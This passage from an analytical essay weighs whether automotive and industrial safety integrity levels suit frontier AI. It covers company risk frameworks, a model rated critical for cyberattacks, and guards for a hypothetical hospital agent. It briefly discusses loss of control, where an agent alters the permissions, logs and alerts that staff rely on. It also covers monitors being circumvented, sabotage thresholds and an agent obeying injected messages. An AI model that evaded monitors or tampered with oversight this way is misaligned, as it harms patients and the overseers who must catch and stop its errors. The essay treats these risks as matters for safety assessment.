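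Grading capability makes sense because developers can test it before anyone knows how people will use the model. A hazard analysis needs a defined function and a set of situations, and a general-purpose model has neither when its training ends. Developers who wait for a use to emerge could also act too late, because they can't recall a stolen model.

Dangerous abilities are also easier to demonstrate than low failure rates. One successful attack proves that a model can carry it out under the test conditions. At its loosest, SIL 1 requires a safety function to fail in fewer than one in ten demands. To show this with 95% confidence, engineers need 29 independent demands in a row without a failure. For the loosest SIL 3 limit, one failure in 1,000 demands, they need about 3,000.

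But the advantage disappears when a developer wants to show that a model lacks an ability. Testers may have used poor prompts or too few tools, and OpenAI treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do. In February, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgment than it liked.

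Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, now in its second version, comes closest to the ASIL procedure. Meta starts from catastrophic outcomes and works out scenarios that could lead to them. It then usually tests the model without safeguards, much as carmakers rate a malfunction without counting the function's internal safety mechanisms. The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign the model one of three risk grades: moderate or lower, high, or critical. A high-rated model can be deployed only if safeguards reduce its risk to moderate or lower, which a second assessment checks.

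ISO 26262 has tables that recommend particular methods for each ASIL, while Meta requires whatever safeguards prove sufficient. Meta's critical grade can also depend on whether safeguards are available, since it covers a model that would uniquely enable a catastrophic scenario when nobody can mitigate the risk in the planned deployment.

Meta has changed both halves of the scheme since the version that METR quoted. The earlier test was whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. A model now counts as high-risk if it could "substantially contribute" to one, which is an easier threshold to meet. At the critical level, Meta previously promised to stop development if it couldn't mitigate the risk. It now permits further development only if catastrophic risks are within acceptable levels. This may lead to the same decision, but it lets Meta decide what is acceptable.

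### What remains of Anthropic's AI Safety Levels

Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs), introduced in 2023, are loosely modeled on the US biosafety levels, four grades of containment for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms, despite having a name that resembles SIL. The analogy suits a model that could cause harm if it escaped or if malicious people obtained it. A SIL instead applies to equipment that is supposed to prevent harm and might fail to do so.

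The ASLs have gradually stopped serving as a ladder. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows that an ASL originally described both a model and its safeguards, but from October 2024 described only the safeguards. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next level by the time it built models at the current one, having concluded that capability thresholds don't naturally fall into discrete levels. A model may be advanced in biology but not in automating research.

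Anthropic rewrote the policy in version 3.0, released in February 2026. In the current version, 3.4 from July 2026, ASLs only describe safeguards for existing models. The "ASL-3 protections", for example, include classifiers that block dangerous requests, access controls and measures against theft. Anthropic found lists of required controls too rigid for future capabilities, so it now recommends that developers make a strong argument that the risk is low. This is close to the assurance case that Adler and Klaes prefer to tables of measures.

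One threshold in the new policy is more like an integrity level than the weapons thresholds are, because it depends on how a model is used as well as what it can do. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that are capable enough that catastrophic sabotage is plausible. The same model could therefore meet the threshold inside an AI company but not in a homework app.

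Another capability that is hard to define precisely is dramatically speeding up AI research. Anthropic has a threshold for this, and one of its tests is whether the rate of progress has doubled, largely because of automation. If a normal year brings a ninefold gain in effective computing scale, a doubled rate would bring an 81-fold gain. In July 2026 the company clarified that it would not count a case where AI contributes a great deal but overall progress stays constant or slows. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold has been difficult to put into practice.

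The rewrite also changed what a threshold obliges Anthropic to do. The policy separates the company's own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic won't commit to following alone. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It does promise to delay development as needed if it has a clear lead in highly capable models and can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research organization GovAI, considers honesty about such constraints better than commitments a company won't keep, but leaves open whether the change will do good overall.

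An integrity level's requirements don't depend on what competitors do, so a carmaker can't relax them for an ASIL D steering function just because other carmakers build theirs badly. Anthropic's argument is somewhat persuasive for risks that spread across society, but it means that crossing a threshold no longer determines what the company must do.

### How GPT-6 Astra became "Critical"

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, has two main capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High in a field needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership decides.

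OpenAI says a model meets the Critical threshold for cyberattacks if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected, critical systems without human help. A model also meets the threshold if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal.

In August 2026 OpenAI couldn't rule out that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached this level. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the company's response, which also followed a separate security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment and put its largest planned run on hold. It required stricter isolation for work with Astra and monitored all of the model's tool use, which increased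 the computing power needed for the monitored activity by roughly 20%. OpenAI also announced it would revise the Preparedness Framework.

On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) designated Astra as its first Critical model. Two days later the company released it as GPT-6 Astra, with stronger protections against harmful cyber activity (OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026)). A model designated Critical can therefore still be released, just as a steering system rated ASIL D can still be used in cars.

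The outside evidence came three months later. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports a test on a simulated company network with stronger security controls than the institute's earlier ranges and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, broke in without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, and that its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

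The result supports the Critical rating, particularly the part about attacking a hardened target when given a general goal. But it is limited because a setup error gave the model a head start and no security team was defending the network. The institute also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which is the right way to measure capability. But an ASIL-style rating would need to include how often an attacker could get past the safeguards on the public version and how many real networks would be breached, and the test measured neither.

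### From capabilities to expected harm

*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from a meeting of experts at Oxford, proposes a way to include those missing estimates. It defines a tier by the harm that developers expect from a system. The estimate of harm would combine tests of the model with information about malicious users and the strength of safeguards. Governments would supply some of this information, since AI companies are poorly placed to survey terrorist groups.

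The memo ranks three methods. Developers should estimate the probability and severity of harm in numbers where the data allow. Otherwise, they should describe representative scenarios, with the full scenario as the top tier and partial versions as lower ones. They should use capability alone only if neither method works. Caputo and colleagues concede that capability tests are relatively simple and avoid uncertain estimates of likelihood and severity. But such tests can miss dangers in models with uneven abilities, and they don't show how much harm follows if safeguards fail.

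Expressing risk in numbers would let developers compare safeguards. A developer could start with an X% chance of harm Y, subtract the measured effect of each safeguard, and choose the cheapest combination that brings the system into an acceptable tier. The memo calls this a risk budget. Alternatively, a regulator could prescribe safeguards for each tier, which is closer to the tables in ISO 26262. This may be safer while nobody can measure the safeguards' effects well. Either way, developers would have to regrade released models, because a new method of bypassing safeguards can raise the risk of a model that hasn't changed.

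Caputo and colleagues consider cybersecurity a good place to start quantifying risk because companies already report incidents. They also expect AI to cause minor harm in weakly protected systems before it can defeat strong ones, which would provide early data. In the UK institute's tests, a model first completed the simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network in April 2026, and the Astra models had beaten the hardened network by December. The order was as expected, but eight months is little time to collect incident data and build a risk model from it. For loss of control, Caputo and colleagues find even the severity hard to estimate, and they regard damage to fundamental rights as inherently qualitative. This is a fair defense of the AI Act's lists, since many Annex III uses threaten rights more than lives.

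Existing frameworks are far from this ideal. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve of them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. A company that adopted the best practices from across the twelve would score 51%.

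These scores need some caution. The benchmark comes from earlier work led by Campos, who is an author of both the audit and the Oxford memo. The audit checks only whether a commitment appears in a document, not whether it is good or the company keeps it. It also predates the 2026 rewrites at Anthropic and Meta.

In its assessment, every company scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept, expressed as a probability and severity of harm. Most relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Several measured their risk relative to competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry. Under IEC 61508, engineers first set the tolerable risk, then derive the SIL from how much a safety function must reduce the risk to reach that level. A developer without a stated tolerance can show that it added safeguards when a model crossed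 a threshold, but outsiders have no fixed standard for judging whether those safeguards were enough.

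## Whether severity, exposure and controllability transfer to advanced AI

The argument for giving advanced AI an ASIL-style level has four premises:

1. Severity: the classes S1 to S3 separate the harms that call for different amounts of care.
2. Exposure: analysts can list the situations in which a failure would be dangerous and estimate how often they arise.
3. Controllability: somebody notices the failure in time and can still act.
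4. Rigor: engineers know methods that make failures rarer, and a higher level requires more of them.

All four hold fairly well for a car's braking system. A harder case is a general-purpose AI agent that uses write access to a hospital's network to book beds, update patient records and prepare drug orders.

### Severity

S3 is the top severity class, however many people die. Total brake failure on a highway is S3 because it can kill the people in the car and perhaps a few others. If the agent deletes one patient's allergy record and the patient dies, that is also S3. So is an error that corrupts every drug order in the hospital, or in a thousand hospitals that use the same agent.

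A simple calculation, meant only as an illustration, shows how much this leaves out. Suppose the tolerable frequency of an event falls in proportion to the deaths it causes, and take the ASIL D hardware target of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour as the limit for one death. The limit for a million deaths is then

10⁻⁸ / 10⁶ = 10⁻¹⁴ per hour

or one failure in about 11 billion years of operation.

Existing standards don't tighten failure limits strictly in proportion to the potential harm. The aircraft limit for catastrophic failures, 10⁻⁹ per hour, is only ten times stricter than the ASIL D target, although an airliner can carry hundreds of people. Bloomfield and Rushby tentatively suggest 10⁻¹² for existential risks, a hundred times looser than the illustration.

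Adding severity classes would let the ASIL table rate larger disasters, but nobody has written the tables of methods for the levels this would create, so the problem would shift to the rigor premise. The table adds class numbers, so it could be extended with S4 for ten deaths, S5 for a hundred, and so on up to S9 for a million. A common, uncontrollable S9 event would then have a sum of 16, six levels above ASIL D.

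Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, warn that minor risks may become intolerable when AI repeats them on a vast scale. But an analyst who rates one event at a time would assign no ASIL to an agent that makes each discharge letter slightly less clear, even if the agent writes millions of them.

### Exposure

Exposure ratings work poorly for misuse because attackers can seek out situations that rarely arise by chance. For example, if an agent obeys hidden instructions only when they appear in a rare file format, an attacker who discovers the flaw can send it such a file every day. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the methods for anticipating misuse as immature, particularly for systems whose abilities depend on prompts, tools and the surrounding software.

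Lohn reasonably replies that anyone who knows cars can drain the brake fluid, yet people don't call cars brittle for that reason, and the law deals with saboteurs. The car industry also has separate procedures for attacks. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) cites the cybersecurity assurance levels in ISO/SAE 21434 and UN rules under which companies assign likelihoods to threats. An AI scheme could likewise rate attacks separately from exposure, which would be tidier, but somebody would still have to estimate how likely they are. One person can also send the same file to every hospital that uses the agent, whereas a saboteur has to reach each car.

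The developer of a general-purpose agent also can't analyze its hazards in advance, because its uses are open-ended. Brakes do one job, but hospital staff might ask such an agent to reschedule surgery, write a script or summarize a lawsuit. The hospital can analyze the hazards if it limits the agent to a few tasks and enforces the limit technically. An agent that can only book beds, for example, has a domain about as well defined as a car's.

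Nuclear engineers have another way to handle a domain with endless possibilities. They define "design basis events", such as the largest credible tsunami, and design the plant to withstand them. Bloomfield and Rushby think this could help with AI, but doubt that anyone can easily list enough events to cover its uses.

Exposure also describes one car at a time. Cars of the same model can share a fault, but they usually meet the triggering situation at different times, so emergency services can deal with the crashes one by one. Copies of an AI agent can all fail at once. Bloomfield and Rushby mention the CrowdStrike crash, in which a faulty update to security software disabled computers around the world. If one hospital loses its drug orders, neighboring hospitals can take its patients, but not if they have lost their orders too. Analysts could treat all the copies as one system and rate their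 simultaneous failure as a separate event. This is a good solution, but it again requires more severity classes.

### Controllability

A driver whose brakes weaken can feel it in the pedal, then downshift, pull the parking brake or steer away. Researchers can test how many drivers manage this. When the hospital agent makes a mistake, the first person to notice may be a nurse who sees a strange dose hours later, after the agent has changed thousands of other records.

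Lohn expects automation to move some car functions to higher ASILs for this reason. A car without a steering wheel can't hand control to a sleeping passenger, and some cyber defense systems may act too fast for a person to intervene.

Speed alone doesn't make the scheme unusable, because C3 already includes failures that nobody can control. If analysts always choose C3 for fast agents, the scheme becomes stricter and less discriminating, but severity and exposure still separate the levels. A potentially fatal event, for example, ranges from ASIL A to ASIL D depending on exposure.

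Loss of control, where people can no longer direct or stop an AI system, is harder to grade by severity, exposure and controllability. Unlike failed brakes, which don't interfere with the steering, an agent with write access might change the permissions, logs and alerts that staff need to notice the problem and stop it. The chance of avoiding harm then depends on what the agent does after the failure, so testing the staff alone can't establish it. Monitoring doesn't resolve this either, because controls that work in testing may fail or be circumvented in real use. Ziosi and colleagues add that there are no relevant historical data on loss of control.

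Hospitals can still make an agent more controllable. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend asking which harms people can recover from. Staff can restore a deleted record if the agent has no access to the backups, but they can't take back a drug a patient has already received. So it would make sense to let the agent change bed bookings immediately but hold its drug orders until a pharmacist approves them.

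### Rigor and the evidence for low failure rates

There is good evidence that rigorous methods work for conventional software. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accident of a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure to verify that the system met its safety requirements. The problems have been in the requirements themselves, as in the 737 MAX crashes, where the requirements did not address the hazard of a single faulty sensor.

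But they also stress that critical systems need orders of magnitude more confidence than everyday ones, and that developers can't reach that confidence by applying everyday methods more diligently. AI developers mostly rely on random tests, robustness checks and red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave. These methods provide very little confidence. A higher level would require better methods, and nobody has identified adequate ones for technology in TR 5469's Class III.

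Could developers skip the methods and simply measure the failure rate? If a system fails at a constant rate λ, the probability that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−λt). To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than λ, this probability must be at most 0.05, which gives

t ≈ 3 / λ

| Level | To show the loosest permitted rate | To show the strictest rate in the band |
|---|---|---|
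| SIL 1 | 3 × 10⁵ hours (34 years) | 3 × 10⁶ hours (340 years) |
| SIL 4 | 3 × 10⁸ hours (34,000 years) | 3 × 10⁹ hours (340,000 years) |

Showing that a system meets SIL 4 takes 1,000 times as many failure-free hours as showing that it meets SIL 1, if both figures use the same end of their bands. Braband and Schäbe's figures, 3 × 10⁶ hours for SIL 1 and 3 × 10⁸ for SIL 4, differ by only a factor of 100 because they use the strict end of the SIL 1 band and the loose end of the SIL 4 band.

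Running many copies of a system accumulates operating hours faster. A million cars driven for an hour a day accumulate 3 × 10⁸ hours in 300 days. A thousand hospital agents running around the clock would take 34 years to reach the same total, and their developer would probably replace the model long before that. Hours logged on the old model are weak evidence about the new one unless engineers can show that the two behave alike.

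Engineers of conventional systems avoid most of this testing because they have other reasons for confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that without such reasons, n hours without a failure give only about even odds of another n. If engineers are already 95% confident, from a careful examination of the design, that there are no faults, the same n hours let them predict about 10n more. A product that needs 10⁵ safe hours in its first year then needs 10⁴ hours of testing, which takes a little over a year with one copy. Each year's experience supports the prediction for the next. This works for brake software, but engineers can't yet examine a large neural network well enough to reach the initial 95% confidence.

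Fixing failures as they appear may not help much either. Bloomfield and Rushby borrow an example from Koopman, who studies the safety of self-driving cars. One system has 100 serious faults, each of which causes a failure once in 100 million demands. Another has 100,000 faults, each of which does so once in 100 billion. Both systems fail about once in a million demands. After a billion demands, testers will have seen nearly all of the first system's faults but only about 1% of the second's. Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that general-purpose AI is more like the second system.

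All these calculations also assume that future use will resemble past use. In 2020, Lohn tested five image classifiers on a thousand pictures that were blurred, darkened, partly covered or otherwise degraded. Accuracy often fell gradually rather than collapsing, so Lohn considers "brittle" a misleading word for AI. Similarly, a speech recognizer got 3% of words wrong on one set of clearly read text and 43% on a set with simulated noise, while humans got 5% and 31% wrong.

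These models are old, but their lesson for integrity levels still applies. Suppose the hospital agent makes a dangerous error in one of every million familiar cases and one of every hundred unfamiliar ones. If 1% of cases are unfamiliar, the overall rate is about one in 10,000, and nearly all of the errors come from that 1%. Lohn suggests a new kind of SIL that would set an acceptable failure rate for each degree of unfamiliarity, from "near-distribution" to "very far". The idea is sensible, but certifiers would face the exposure problem again, because they would need to know how often each degree occurs.

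### When a guard can carry the requirement

If engineers can't show that the AI is reliable enough, they may be able to assign some or all of the safety requirement to another component. ASIL decomposition lets two independent ASIL B components together meet an ASIL D requirement. At the extreme, a separate guard meets ASIL D alone and the AI needs no ASIL.

The division works only to the extent that the parts fail independently. Two components that each fail once in 10,000 demands would fail together once in 100 million if their failures were independent, but Bloomfield and Rushby see no feasible way to confirm independence at such rates. Pairing a neural network with a conventional guard is more convincing than pairing it with a second network, because engineers can assure the guard by itself.

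Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, make the best case for this approach. A car can use AI for smooth cruise control while radar and simple rules prevent collisions. In an industrial plant with an independent safety function, they would add the AI alongside the existing controller. A monitor tracks the plant's state and selects which of the two controls the plant in each control cycle. The AI can keep learning, because the safety argument doesn't depend on what it has learned. If the plant has no separate safety function, engineers must show that the monitor switches over in time, that the existing controller can then avoid danger, and that neither the AI nor the monitor can disable that controller.

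An AI that often triggers the safety function places extra demands on the guard, which is why TR 5469 puts such an AI in level C. Winther and Fredriksen overlook these demands when they regard it as a reliability problem rather than a safety problem. A guard that fails once in 1,000 demands will fail about once in 1,000 years if it is needed once a year, but in less than three years on average if a poor AI triggers it every day. Engineers must therefore limit how often the AI triggers the guard, or build a better guard.

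A simple guard is possible when checking an action is easier than choosing it, and when the guard can measure what it needs without AI. A drone that must stay inside a fixed area meets both conditions, since a guard can use ordinary navigation equipment to detect that the drone is leaving and turn it back. There must also be a safe action for the guard to take. Self-driving cars are harder to guard. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests in which automatic emergency brakes were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but useless against sideways collisions at intersections. A more capable guard would need AI to recognize other road users, and engineers would then have to assure that AI.

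In the hospital, a simple guard program could reject doses above a fixed maximum, block mass deletions and keep the agent away from the backups. It couldn't determine whether the agent was right to remove a penicillin allergy from someone's record. A correct edit and a fatal one both look normal, and the difference depends on facts about the patient that the guard doesn't have. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a similar problem with language models, where a guard may be unable to determine whether a request to rewrite a text comes from a plagiarist or from someone improving their English. They conclude that general rules in a guard for general-purpose AI give only weak assurance. Giving the hospital's agent a narrower job would allow a stronger guard but make the agent less useful.

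### NVIDIA's attempt at a score

The chipmaker NVIDIA has tried to transfer the three factors directly. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) describes a process that applied from August 2025. Each system first gets a preliminary grade from 1 to 5, based on its highest score for intended use, capabilities or autonomy. Use in transportation or healthcare scores 3, but a wide variety of undefined capabilities scores 5. The general-purpose hospital agent therefore gets a 5 and needs approval from an independent committee. Restricting the agent to a well-tested domain could lower its grade.

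Engineers then score each hazard from 1 to 64. NVIDIA describes the score as likelihood × severity × observability, and calculates it as

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

| Term | Possible scores |
|---|---|
| Frequency | Very low 1, low 2, medium 3, high 4 |
| Duration | Transient 0.5, intermittent 1, permanent 2 |
| Speed of onset | Gradual 0.5, rapid 1, instantaneous 2 |
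| Detectability | Easy 0.5, hard 1, latent fault 2 |
| Predictability | Localized 0.5, uniform 1, random 2 |

The severity term doesn't include how badly people are hurt or how many. Suppose a latent fault could make the agent permanently delete every patient's allergy records, instantly and at random, with low probability. The score is 2 × 4 × 4 = 32, and it would be the same if the fault deleted old cafeteria menus instead. A sudden, permanent and random brake failure with very low probability would score 16, so deleting the menus would rank above a potentially fatal crash. The preliminary grade partly corrects for this by taking the industry into account, but it can't distinguish between two hazards of the same product.

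The other terms have problems too. High frequency counts only four times as much as very low frequency, while each of the upper steps on ASIL's exposure scale represents a roughly tenfold increase. Observability replaces controllability, but someone may notice a failure and still be unable to stop it.

NVIDIA's sample analysis of a model that could spread disinformation gives an initial score of 49 and a score of 5 after safeguards. The table can't produce 49, since the nearest possible scores are 48 and 64. This may be a mistake in a template, but it suggests that nobody checked the example against the formula.

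NVIDIA also leaves out the second half of the SIL method, which assigns specific controls to each risk. It considers this infeasible across so many products, so engineering teams choose their own controls. NVIDIA reasonably says that relative scores matter more than exact ones, but the severity term puts the risks in the wrong order.

### Probabilistic risk assessment

Probabilistic risk assessment traces the sequences of events that lead to harm instead of using the three fixed ratings. In a nuclear plant, analysts combine the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts to estimate the probability of core damage. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that this method can't be applied unchanged to AI, because engineers can't divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates and because an AI system may fail in new ways. In their version, assessors start from a system's capabilities,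 knowledge and access, trace how these could lead to harm, and estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as powers of ten. They record the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate.

For the hospital agent, one sequence might begin with a malicious message. The ranges below are invented:

| Step | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Malicious messages reach the agent | 10 to 100 a year |
| The agent obeys a message | 0.1% to 1% |
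| The guard misses the resulting action | 1% to 10% |
| Staff notice too late | 10% to 100% |

Multiplying the low ends gives one harmful event in 100,000 years, and multiplying the high ends gives one in ten years. The calculation also assumes that each percentage accounts for the earlier steps. A message clever enough to fool the agent may be more likely to fool the guard.

This handles several of the earlier difficulties better than an ASIL does, because attackers have their own step, the guard's contribution is visible, and severity can be an estimated number of patients instead of S3. The result can still be used to set a level, since aircraft engineers use probabilistic failure analysis when they determine safety measures under the DAL scheme. But Ziosi and colleagues caution that risk modeling for the most capable AI is at an early stage, that assessors may have to rely on expert judgment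 where data are scarce, and that a single score can hide the uncertainty. A range from once in ten years to once in 100,000 years is too wide to show whether the agent is safe enough, but the hospital can use it to see what to measure next. If realistic tests found that the guard misses only 1% of the harmful actions, the worst estimate would improve from once in ten years to once in a hundred.
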